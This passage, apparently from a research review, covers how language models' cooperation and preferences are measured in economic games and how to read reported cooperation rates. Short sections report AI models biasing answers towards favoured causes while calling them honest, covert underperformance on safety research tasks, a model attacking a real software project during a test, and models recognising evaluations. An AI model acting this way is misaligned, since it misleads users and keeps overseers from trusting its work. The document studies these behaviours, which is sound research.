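| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, estimated | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, estimated | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
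| Selfish model, planted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish model, estimated | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral model, planted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral model, estimated | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's β of 0.61 suggests a strong dislike of coming out ahead, but its responses to cooperation would fit other values too. If κ is 0, any β above about 0.56 makes a second mover return cooperation under all six sets of payoffs, as GPT-4o did. These responses therefore give β a lower limit but no upper one. They also fit a fixed rule of cooperating unless the partner has defected, without any weighing of payoffs. Lu and colleagues present the weights as a summary of behaviour, not as GPT-4o's true preferences.

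The estimation only partly recovered the planted preferences. The moral model's κ was near its target, but its β was 0.44 when it should have been 0. The selfish model's κ was further from 0 than before training. This is partly because the fine-tuning didn't fully work. The selfish model never cooperated as second mover but always cooperated as first mover, even though defecting would have earned it more given its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues also suggest that κ is hard to estimate when a player expects its partner to behave much as it does, because the two parts of the utility function then predict similar choices.

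The moral model's behaviour was more encouraging than its estimated weights. It returned cooperation in every run under five of the six sets of payoffs, but in only 32% of runs under the other. Under those payoffs, the two players earned a total of 90 points if both cooperated and 100 if only one did. A player who asks what would happen if everyone followed its strategy has less reason to cooperate then, so fine-tuning seems to have made the model's choices depend on payoffs that had not affected GPT-4o's.

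Prompting is an easier way to give a model a preference. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave three versions of GPT-3.5 roles such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader" and had them play a dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models in altruistic and cooperative roles gave and cooperated the most, those in selfish and competitive roles the least, and a neutral control fell in between. However, the data convincingly supported only three of the ten hypotheses tested. Because a role such as "philanthropist" specifies no numerical weight, this kind of test can check whether the roles come out in the right order but not whether a numerical estimate is accurate.

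Prompts sometimes work less well than that. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that described GPT-4o as self-interested or as moral, it cooperated at a high rate under both descriptions, and the payoffs still had little effect on its choices.

### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

The most thorough test so far is by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They prompted Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B with numerical weights, estimated those weights in three games, and checked whether the estimates from one game predicted choices in another.

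Each game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, this was the number of tokens they contributed. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse if they took too much.

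The choices also changed an environmental score, which never affected anyone's earnings. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment, so a model that cared about the partner and one that cared about the environment would choose differently. The prompt told the model what rule the partner followed, such as copying the model's last choice. Telling the model this rule largely avoids the problem of unknown beliefs that Bauer and colleagues faced.

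Abels and colleagues assumed a utility function with weights on tokens, the gap between the players' earnings, and the environment. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and the weight on the gap is negative for a player who likes inequality. Another parameter, the partner's share, is the fraction of the weight on tokens that goes to the partner's tokens. If it is 0, only the player's own tokens count, and if it is 1/2, both players' tokens count equally.

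To estimate these weights, the researchers created 500 scenarios per game with different payoffs, partners and lengths. They varied the scenarios because the same contribution can reflect different motives. In the collective-risk dilemma, suppose the players are 4 tokens short of the threshold and one player has 10 tokens left. If falling short carries a 90% chance of losing all 10, a selfish player will contribute 4 to avoid an expected loss of 9. If it carries a 50% chance of losing half, the expected loss is only 2.5 tokens, so a player who contributes 4 must care about something besides its own earnings.

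A model's choices may also serve its preferences poorly. A model that contributes little may be selfish, or it may not account for how contributing now will make its partner more generous in later rounds. If researchers assume that the model plans perfectly, they will mistake short-sightedness for selfishness. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five features of the model's decision-making along with its preferences: how sensitive it is to differences in utility, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice, and how often it lapses and chooses at random.

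The formula for the probability of a choice combines these features:

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/11

P_full is the probability of the choice if the model considers all remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability if it considers only the current one. Both already include the sensitivity and the tendency to repeat. The model considers only the current round with probability ω, and with probability ε it lapses and picks one of the 11 possible choices uniformly at random. Suppose that for a contribution of 4 tokens, P_full is 0.4 and P_one is 0.1, and that ω is 0.25 and ε is 0.11. Then P is about 0.30.

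Abels and colleagues ran 100 of the 500 scenarios ten times each, which helps to separate erratic choices from deliberate ones. They wrote 24 profiles that described priorities in words, without numbers. One profile was an instruction to care only about other people's material outcomes. Twenty-three profiles had target weights, and the other described a player with none of these priorities. The control prompt included no profile.

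The same models also completed 15 tests that elicit preferences through isolated decisions. Ten were established tests for people, such as choosing from a list of ways to divide money with a passive recipient, and the researchers designed the other five. They analysed the answers with the same utility function.

### How well the planted weights came back

The estimates broadly followed the profiles. The correlation between planted and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma and 0.83 in the 15 tests. The table gives average estimates for some of the targets.

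| Planted preference | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from the 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on tokens | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Weight on tokens | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Weight on tokens | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Weight against inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Weight against inequality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weight on the environment | 1 | 0.42 to 0.99, depending on the game | 0.95 |

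The correlations are high largely because the extreme profiles are easy to tell apart. Moderate profiles are harder to distinguish, and in the games, models meant to give tokens a weight of 1/3 looked almost the same as those meant to give them 1/2. The estimates recovered the profile that cared only about the environment almost perfectly in the collective-risk dilemma, but in the common-pool resource dilemma its average weight on the environment was only 0.42.

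When an estimate misses its target, either the estimation is wrong or the model didn't act on the profile as written. Abels and colleagues tested which was the case using scenarios they had left out of the fitting. The estimated weights gave better predictions than the planted weights, even when the researchers refitted the decision-making features around the planted weights. At least some of the misses therefore reflect how the models actually behaved. Assuming near-perfect planning when estimating preferences also made predictions worse, which supports fitting preferences and mistakes together.

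A harder test is to fit all the parameters in one game and use them without adjustment to predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues compared these predictions with those for an imaginary player with the planted preferences who always chose optimally.

| Prediction score | What it measures | Estimates from another game, compared with the optimal player |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the likeliest predicted choice is the actual one | As good or better in most cases; slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool resource dilemma, and for Muse from that game to the public goods game |
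| Negative log-likelihood | The penalty for giving a low probability to the actual choice | Better in every case |
| Ranked probability score | A similar penalty that is smaller for near misses | Better in every case |
| Calibration error | The gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies | Better except from the common-pool resource dilemma to the public goods game |
| Outcome distance | The error in predicted earnings, inequality and environmental effects | Mixed |

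The improvement in log-likelihood overstates the estimates' advantage, because the optimal player gives almost no probability to any choice but the best one and so scores very badly whenever a model chooses anything else. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the estimates still usually did at least as well as a prediction that used the actual profile. Observing a model in one game can thus be as useful for predicting its choices in another as knowing what its prompt told it to value. The collective-risk dilemma was the best game to learn from, perhaps because contributing has a personal cost but can prevent a shared loss.

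Estimates of the weights on tokens and on the environment generally matched the weights in a game less closely when they came from the 15 tests than when they came from another game. For the weight on the partner's share, the source made little difference.

### What this leaves open about defaults

The results of the tests and the games differed most in the control condition, where the models had no profile to follow. In the 15 tests, all three models valued the partner's tokens about as much as their own and gave considerable weight to the environment. In all three games, the partner's share was close to 0 and the models gave the environment less weight. Short-sightedness can't explain the whole difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

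In the same games, the average share was 0.93 when the planted preference was to care only about the partner's tokens. The method can therefore detect altruism, so finding none in the control condition means that the models chose much as a selfish player would.

This doesn't show that the models are selfish by default. A profile tells the model what goal to pursue, and Abels and colleagues wrote the profiles in the same terms as their utility function. A model's default disposition may not fit those terms. For example, the function has no term for repaying kindness, so that motive would appear in the estimates as some other weight or as a mistake. The models may also have assumed that players are supposed to pursue their own interest, as GPT-4o seemed to in Li and Shirado's games.

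Fine-tuning has a similar limitation. Lu and colleagues showed that training on a few hundred examples can make GPT-4o's choices follow a utility function more closely, but this doesn't mean that the original GPT-4o had one. When the estimate doesn't match the utility function used in training, it is unclear whether the training or the estimation failed. Researchers could test the estimation alone by generating choices from a known utility function without a language model.

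The best available check for untrained defaults is whether the estimated weights predict new choices, including choices in the same game described differently. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, as a contribution to a community or work on a community resource, so the near-zero share may reflect that description more than how these models generally treat a partner.

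## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour outside the game

Abels and colleagues found that weights fitted in one game help to predict a model's choices in another. But people who treat a cooperation rate as evidence of values usually expect a cooperative model also to share a computing budget fairly or give honest advice, in situations where nobody lists the options and payoffs. A preference that appears only when a prompt offers two options is a default way of answering such prompts rather than a motive.

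### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether each model's choices fit a single utility function. The fit was better for more capable models. They concluded that models develop coherent values that developers did not deliberately put there, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

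However, a model that ranks outcomes coherently may not be motivated by them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this by offering highly ranked outcomes as rewards for good writing.

They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between outcomes of four kinds. Three kinds involved saving lives, for example those of 1,000 people of a given religion, 60 people from a given country or 60 giant pandas. The fourth was political policies. They fitted utilities for each model and each kind of outcome, then tested them on pairs they had held back. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of these choices on average, and 89% in the worst case.

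Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, translations from Chinese and reports on technical failures. Each task was presented in the prompt as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, the model wrote one entry to win an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another to win an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other models judged the two entries without seeing the rewards. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, for a total of 8,400 pairs.

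The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, leaving out ties. Versions of equal quality would each win 50% of the time.

| Comparison | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
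| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. The judges saw no difference in more than half of the pairs in this comparison.

The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better than they did under the ordinary prompt, and the judges could detect the difference. Yet a highly preferred outcome produced no improvement over that prompt. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the rewards were too weak. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better writing than a competition with no reward. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

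The models wrote worse when winning would fund a harmful cause than when it would fund nothing, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor. But the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The models may have reacted to the harmful content of the prompt, regardless of how they would have ranked those causes.

The null result has limits. For three of the four kinds of outcome, even a low-ranked reward saved somebody, so the study compared good outcomes with better ones. It also left out the most capable models because of their cost. Most importantly, it measured writing quality, whereas cooperating in a game takes no extra effort. A model could pick the considerate action whenever it has a choice and still write equally well for every reward.

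### Advice, refusals and effort

Giving advice resembles choosing in a game more than writing an essay does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 entities to which a user might donate. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two entities the user should support. The models' advice closely matched their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. All five also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved entities they liked less.

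The advice is weaker evidence than these correlations suggest, because in both questions the model chooses between the same two entities. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. The refusals are more informative, because refusing is a different kind of behaviour from ranking and nobody had asked the models to act on their preferences.

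Preferences had much less influence on how well the models did a task. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would let the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, but they used only ten entities there and could have missed a small effect.

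They offer two explanations. Training may push models so strongly to help the user that their preferences hardly affect the quality of their work. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, which are enough to produce a ranking but not to guide behaviour. If training suppresses preferences, they might reappear in tasks where it is unclear what a good answer is.

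In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend, and an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause or, in other versions, to a bad one. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause, although the user had asked for accuracy. In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million to help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising until it reached 36 million. Its summarized reasoning described the estimate as honest throughout.

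In another test, users asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in separate conversations. This is better evidence of transfer than the giraffe estimates, because the researchers measured the preference independently of the behaviour it was supposed to explain, whereas for the giraffe estimates they inferred the models' values from the bias itself. Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

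OpenAI reported a larger effect on effort in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks when the prompt called them safety research than when it called them capabilities research. The drop accompanied ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but the result suggests that a model's values can affect its effort. As in Zhou and Ackerman's finding about harmful causes, models did worse work when they had a reason to object, but attractive rewards did not make them do better.

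### The same dilemma as a game and as a story

These studies concern preferences over donations, policies and activities, not cooperation. Researchers can test whether cooperation in games carries over to realistic situations by giving a model the same dilemma in both forms.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested language models in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. They adapted GovSim, an earlier simulation in which model agents draw on a shared resource. They wrote a neutral version of each game and three versions that raised a moral issue. In these, business partners had agreed to report their earnings truthfully, technology companies could violate their users' privacy, and manufacturers could use a cheaper but environmentally harmful process. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal, and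 their partner either always cooperated or always defected.

In the privacy story, violating privacy earns a company more whatever its competitor does, just as defecting does in the standard table. Suppose 100 new users choose between two companies each month, and each user is worth one unit of profit. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50 users. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the total to 60, and each gets 30.

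The table shows the average cooperation rate over both games. In the public goods game, the rate is the share of the endowment that the model contributed.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
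| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral side. A model's cooperation rate in the neutral game was therefore a poor guide to its rate in the stories, but the models ranked in nearly the same order in both, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. This is some evidence of a disposition that persists when the description changes, at least in models from 2024 and 2025 playing games with identical rules.

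The disposition to cooperate doesn't look like a general concern about harm. Of the three stories, most models cooperated most in the one about truthful reporting, where defection hurts only the partner, and least in the one about privacy, where it also harms users who have no say. Backmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the players are partners in the reporting story and competitors in the other two. All models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game for them.

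Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with one-shot games in *GT-HarmBench*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into stories, 490 of which were prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each of 15 models played both sides. On average, both sides cooperated in 47% of the stories. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time.

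A version between these two extremes kept the stories but added the numerical payoffs. Across the prisoner's dilemma and one other game, the share of outcomes that were best for the two players together fell by about 11 percentage points. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Adding a payoff table is therefore enough to make some models play for points.

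Models that look alike in an abstract game can behave very differently in the stories. In *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all defected almost every time. In the stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated with itself in 75% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 59% and Gemini 3 Flash in 18%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 98%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. *CoopEval* told the models to maximize their points, which may account for part of the difference. But an abstract test in which nearly every model has a cooperation rate close to zero can't predict which models will cooperate elsewhere.

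A model may cooperate in the stories for reasons other than concern for the other player. A limit on autonomous weapons also protects people outside the game, and a model could prefer the word "limit" to "accelerate" because developers trained it to be cautious. The two versions rank the players' payoffs the same way, but a model that cares about outsiders faces a different decision in each. In the written reasoning of four models, Cobben and colleagues found more arguments about everyone's welfare when both sides cooperated, and more arguments about maximizing one's own payoff when they did not. Concern about AI safety was also more common in the cooperative cases, so at least two motives may be involved.

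A model responding to a story still only states its decision in words, and it may do something else when it can act. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a model that attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test, although it often answered that such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked it separately. This shows that what a model does as an agent can differ from its judgement about the same situation, although the test didn't involve a social dilemma.

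### Teams that share a budget

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) compared how models behave in games with how they perform in longer agentic work. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then used copies of each model to form four teams that had to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. The teams shared a single limit on how much text they could read and write. If an early team used too much, later teams could run out before the report was finished.

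The researchers scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and estimated how these scores varied with behaviour in the games, controlling for model size and results on three tests of general ability. The table shows the estimated change in each score, in points out of 100, when a game measure is one standard deviation higher and the other measures stay the same.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
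|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort decides everyone's payoff | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Larger contribution to the group in a public goods game | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |
| Larger contribution towards avoiding a shared loss | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Taking more from a shared resource | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Withdrawing more from a pool to improve one's own part of a joint product | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |

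Kumar and colleagues conclude that games can serve as a quick test of how well a model will work in a team, but the directions of the estimated effects don't support a simple version of this claim. Models that contributed more in the public goods game, the closest of the six to a prisoner's dilemma, produced less accurate and less complete reports. The two measures of taking from a shared resource have very large effects on quality in opposite directions, although they describe nearly the same behaviour, which suggests that the analysis had trouble separating them. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but behaviour in the games varies only between the 41 models, so the estimates are probably less certain than they appear.

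The most consistent result is in the last row, where higher withdrawals go with worse reports on all three scores. In that game, a player loses a point for each token it withdraws, and the whole group fails if its members withdraw too little. A high figure could therefore reflect waste, or even a willingness to lose points for the group, rather than greed.

Report scores also don't measure cooperation, since a team that saves money for its colleagues could write a worse report than a selfish team. Researchers could use the existing experiment to test cooperation more directly, by recording how much each team spends when it knows that others depend on the same budget and comparing this with its choices in the shared-resource game.

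### Recognizing the game or the test

Abstract games may also predict other behaviour poorly because models have read about them and answer from memory. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by gradually disguising four well-known games. As long as the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly every time, even when the researchers changed the payoffs or stopped naming the game. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models tested chose erratically between them. The smallest model mostly defected in the named game, but this depended on the prompt's framing, not the payoffs. Both its defection and the larger models' cooperation were responses to familiar words, so neither would be much evidence of how the models behave when those words are absent.

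A model may also notice that it is being tested, whether or not it recognizes the game. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models give more socially desirable answers when they recognize a personality test. The same shift could raise cooperation in a game, but a model that looks for the textbook answer might defect instead.

Cobben and colleagues found such recognition in only 0.34% of cases on average in the written reasoning of ten models. This probably understates how often it happens. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) counted how often three recent models mentioned being in a test or simulation during a cooperation experiment. In the basic version, GLM 5.3 did so in 19% of its responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated that the setting was an evaluation, these figures rose only to 46% and 29%,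 and GPT 5.6 Sol almost never mentioned it. Models often leave out even what the prompt has told them, so the lack of such mentions in other experiments is weak evidence that they took the situation to be real.

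## How to read a reported cooperation rate

In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 one-shot games. This result is good evidence of how the model will answer the same prompt again, weaker evidence that it generally tends to cooperate, and still weaker evidence that it cares what its partner gets. An evaluator can work out in five steps which of these conclusions a reported rate supports.

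### Step 1: Work out what the number covers

The 100 answers are a sample of those the model could give to one prompt. The usual 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 91% to 99%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 data points, the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model always gives the same answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100 of Li and Shirado's games, so the formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, as if the model could never defect.

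One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 95 of 100, this gives about 89% to 98%. For 100 of 100, it gives about 96% to 100%.

The Wilson interval still covers only repeats of the same prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, says that agreement between repeated runs generalizes only to that prompt and that model. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for claims that have statistical support but don't hold beyond the exact setup of the experiment. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population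 of similar questions, and each accuracy needs its own interval.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error that comes from sampling both prompts and answers. For one model and one game, it reduces to

variance of the average rate = W/V + R/(V × K).

V is the number of wordings, and K is the number of repeats of each. W is the variance of the cooperation rate between wordings, and R is the average variance between repeats of one wording. More repeats shrink only the term containing R. Suppose a model cooperates 75% of the time on average, and its rate varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then W is 0.04 and R is about 0.15.

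| Design | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 repeats | 100 | 20.4 points |
| 1 wording, 10,000 repeats | 10,000 | 20.0 points |
| 20 wordings, 5 repeats each | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 100 wordings, 1 answer each | 100 | 4.4 points |

Researchers who use only one wording can't estimate W, so they won't know how large this error is. Wording sometimes matters little. In the safety benchmark that Messing studied, it explained under 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of model to judge the answers mattered far more. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find the main source of error.

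How a prompt is written can have a very large effect on cooperation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent, in either a paragraph or a bulleted list, that it was strategic and wanted to maximize its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a check on DeepSeek alone would have missed the problem.

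Getting 100 answers from one model is also not equivalent to getting answers from 100 people. Lin (2025) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that answers from separate conversations may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but they all come from the same network and training. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts. Li and Shirado's sample size is therefore closer to one than to 100 for a claim about how GPT-4o plays under varied wordings.

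The evaluator should also check whether the researchers left out any answers. Suppose a model cooperates in 95 of 100 valid answers, but the researchers had to replace 20 refusals to get those 100. The model then cooperated in 95 of 120 attempts, or 79%. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of invalid answers, which only four of the twelve published studies they reviewed had done.

Researchers may also have tried other prompts and dropped them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices. Depending on the combination, the results showed a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Vaccaro wants researchers to register their prompts and analysis in advance and disclose how many prompts they tried during development.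 Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a striking result. This reply is persuasive because rerunning a published prompt can confirm the 95 but can't reveal the prompts the researchers discarded.

Researchers also disagree about which temperature to use. Wang and colleagues recommend the provider's default and found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 did not affect how consistently four models chose. Lin warns that a temperature of 0 can make a model look more stable than it is in ordinary use. For example, a model that answers with one letter and gives cooperation a probability of 55% would cooperate every time at temperature 0. Evaluators who want to know how a model will behave in deployment should test it at the temperature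 it will use there.

### Step 2: Find the aim in the prompt

Li and Shirado didn't give GPT-4o a goal, so their result shows its default disposition under their wording. If they had told it to maximize its points, 95 defections would have revealed little about that disposition.

The aim a prompt gives the model is easy to overlook because many researchers treat it as part of the game. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints a "canonical" prisoner's dilemma prompt that tells the model to maximize its total points. A "moralized" version keeps that goal but describes defection as exploiting the other person. Ye and colleagues also compared canonical and moralized instructions and found that models cooperated more under the moralized ones. This shows how wording affects models that have been given a selfish aim, but not what they would do without one.

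In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) gave models no character to play because they wanted to study baseline behaviour. But their prompt still told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. The models' opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so cooperating could never earn a model more points later. Models that cooperated may not have inferred this, or may not have followed the instruction.

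Some prompts suggest a goal without stating it. Pal and colleagues described the total number of points as the player's "final reward". This was not equivalent to telling the models to maximize points, since adding that instruction changed most of the models' choices.

Published guidance differs on what the prompt should include. Wang and colleagues recommend including the payment rules that economists normally use, so that researchers can compare models with people. Lin warns that a prompt that specifies the task too strongly may measure instruction-following, while one that specifies too little may lead the model to solve a different problem from the one intended. Researchers can run separate versions of the game with no stated aim, with a payment rule, and with an explicit instruction to maximize points. If cooperation falls from 95% to near zero only under the explicit instruction, the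 model cooperates by default, but a user can easily override that default.

### Step 3: Check that the model understands the game

A model may cooperate because it has misread the payoffs. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks, but found that nearly all the published studies they reviewed left them out.

Fontana and colleagues developed a set of such questions for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some were about the rules, such as the lowest possible payoff in a round. Others asked what a player had done in a particular round, or how many points a player had so far. The three models they tested mostly answered with 80% to 100% accuracy. In an earlier version of the prompt, Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and did much worse on the totals, which the researchers could not have seen from the cooperation rate. They then put the totals in the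 prompt.

Researchers can also test models' comprehension with questions written for people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gave models the comprehension test from an earlier human experiment on a game in which players choose between taking and passing. Most models, but not all, had a success rate above 97%. Using the same test makes it easier to tell whether models and people differ in how they play or in how well they understand the rules.

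For Li and Shirado's game, an evaluator could ask the model how many points each player ends up with in each of the four outcomes, and which option earns the model more against each choice by the partner. It is better to ask this in a separate conversation, because asking which option earns more may suggest to the model that it should want to earn more.

Checking that a model knows the rules is not enough, because models that knew the rules of de Melo and colleagues' harmony game still often chose the worse action. The evaluator should also run a version in which points given to the partner disappear, so that the model loses 100 points by giving and helps nobody. If it still gives 95 times out of 100, its original choices are poor evidence of concern for the partner.

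### Step 4: Test the rival explanations

Several explanations fit the same 95 cooperative choices. The table lists a cheap test for each.

| Possible explanation | Test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model values its partner's points at more than half its own | Dictator game with 100 points, in which the partner receives double | Gives all 100 |
| It dislikes unequal outcomes | Same dictator game | Gives about 33, so both end up with 67 |
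| It follows a custom of dividing things in half | Same dictator game | Gives 50 |
| It wants points and expects its partner to choose as it does | Ask how likely the partner is to give if the model gives, and if the model keeps its points | The first probability is at least 50 percentage points higher |
| It reacts to the word "give" or to the order of the options | Rename the options and swap their order | The cooperation rate changes |
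| It cooperates without weighing the costs | Change how much the partner receives for each point given | The rate hardly changes |
| It repeats an answer it associates with a familiar game | Put the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story | The rate changes |

In Li and Shirado's dictator game, GPT-4o gave away half its points on average. This fits both a custom of giving half and a dislike of inequality. Doubling what the partner receives would distinguish the two, because a model following the custom would still give half, while one seeking equal outcomes would give a third.

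Asking a model about its beliefs adds only one or two questions to a test. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of 24 games, records a model's cooperation rate, its stated motive, and what it expects its opponent to do. A test for correlated choice needs both predictions in the table.

The most informative test for altruism is to vary how many points the partner receives for each point the model gives. If the partner receives only half a point, an altruist would give only if it valued the partner's points at least twice as much as its own, so a model that still gives is probably not weighing the payoffs at all.

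*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used four versions of the prisoner's dilemma that could help measure how much a model values its partner's points. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 3 points, while defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 4, 5, 6 or 7, depending on the version, and the cooperator nothing. In a one-shot game, an altruist who expects its partner to cooperate would also cooperate if it valued the partner's points at least 1/3, 2/3, 1 or 4/3 as much as its own, respectively. The study used repeated games, so its cooperation rates don't measure these weights directly.

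The unfamiliar story could describe two workshops that each hold 100 kilograms of a material worth twice as much to the other workshop. It should not add a moral issue or harm to outsiders, since either could change the model's choice on its own.

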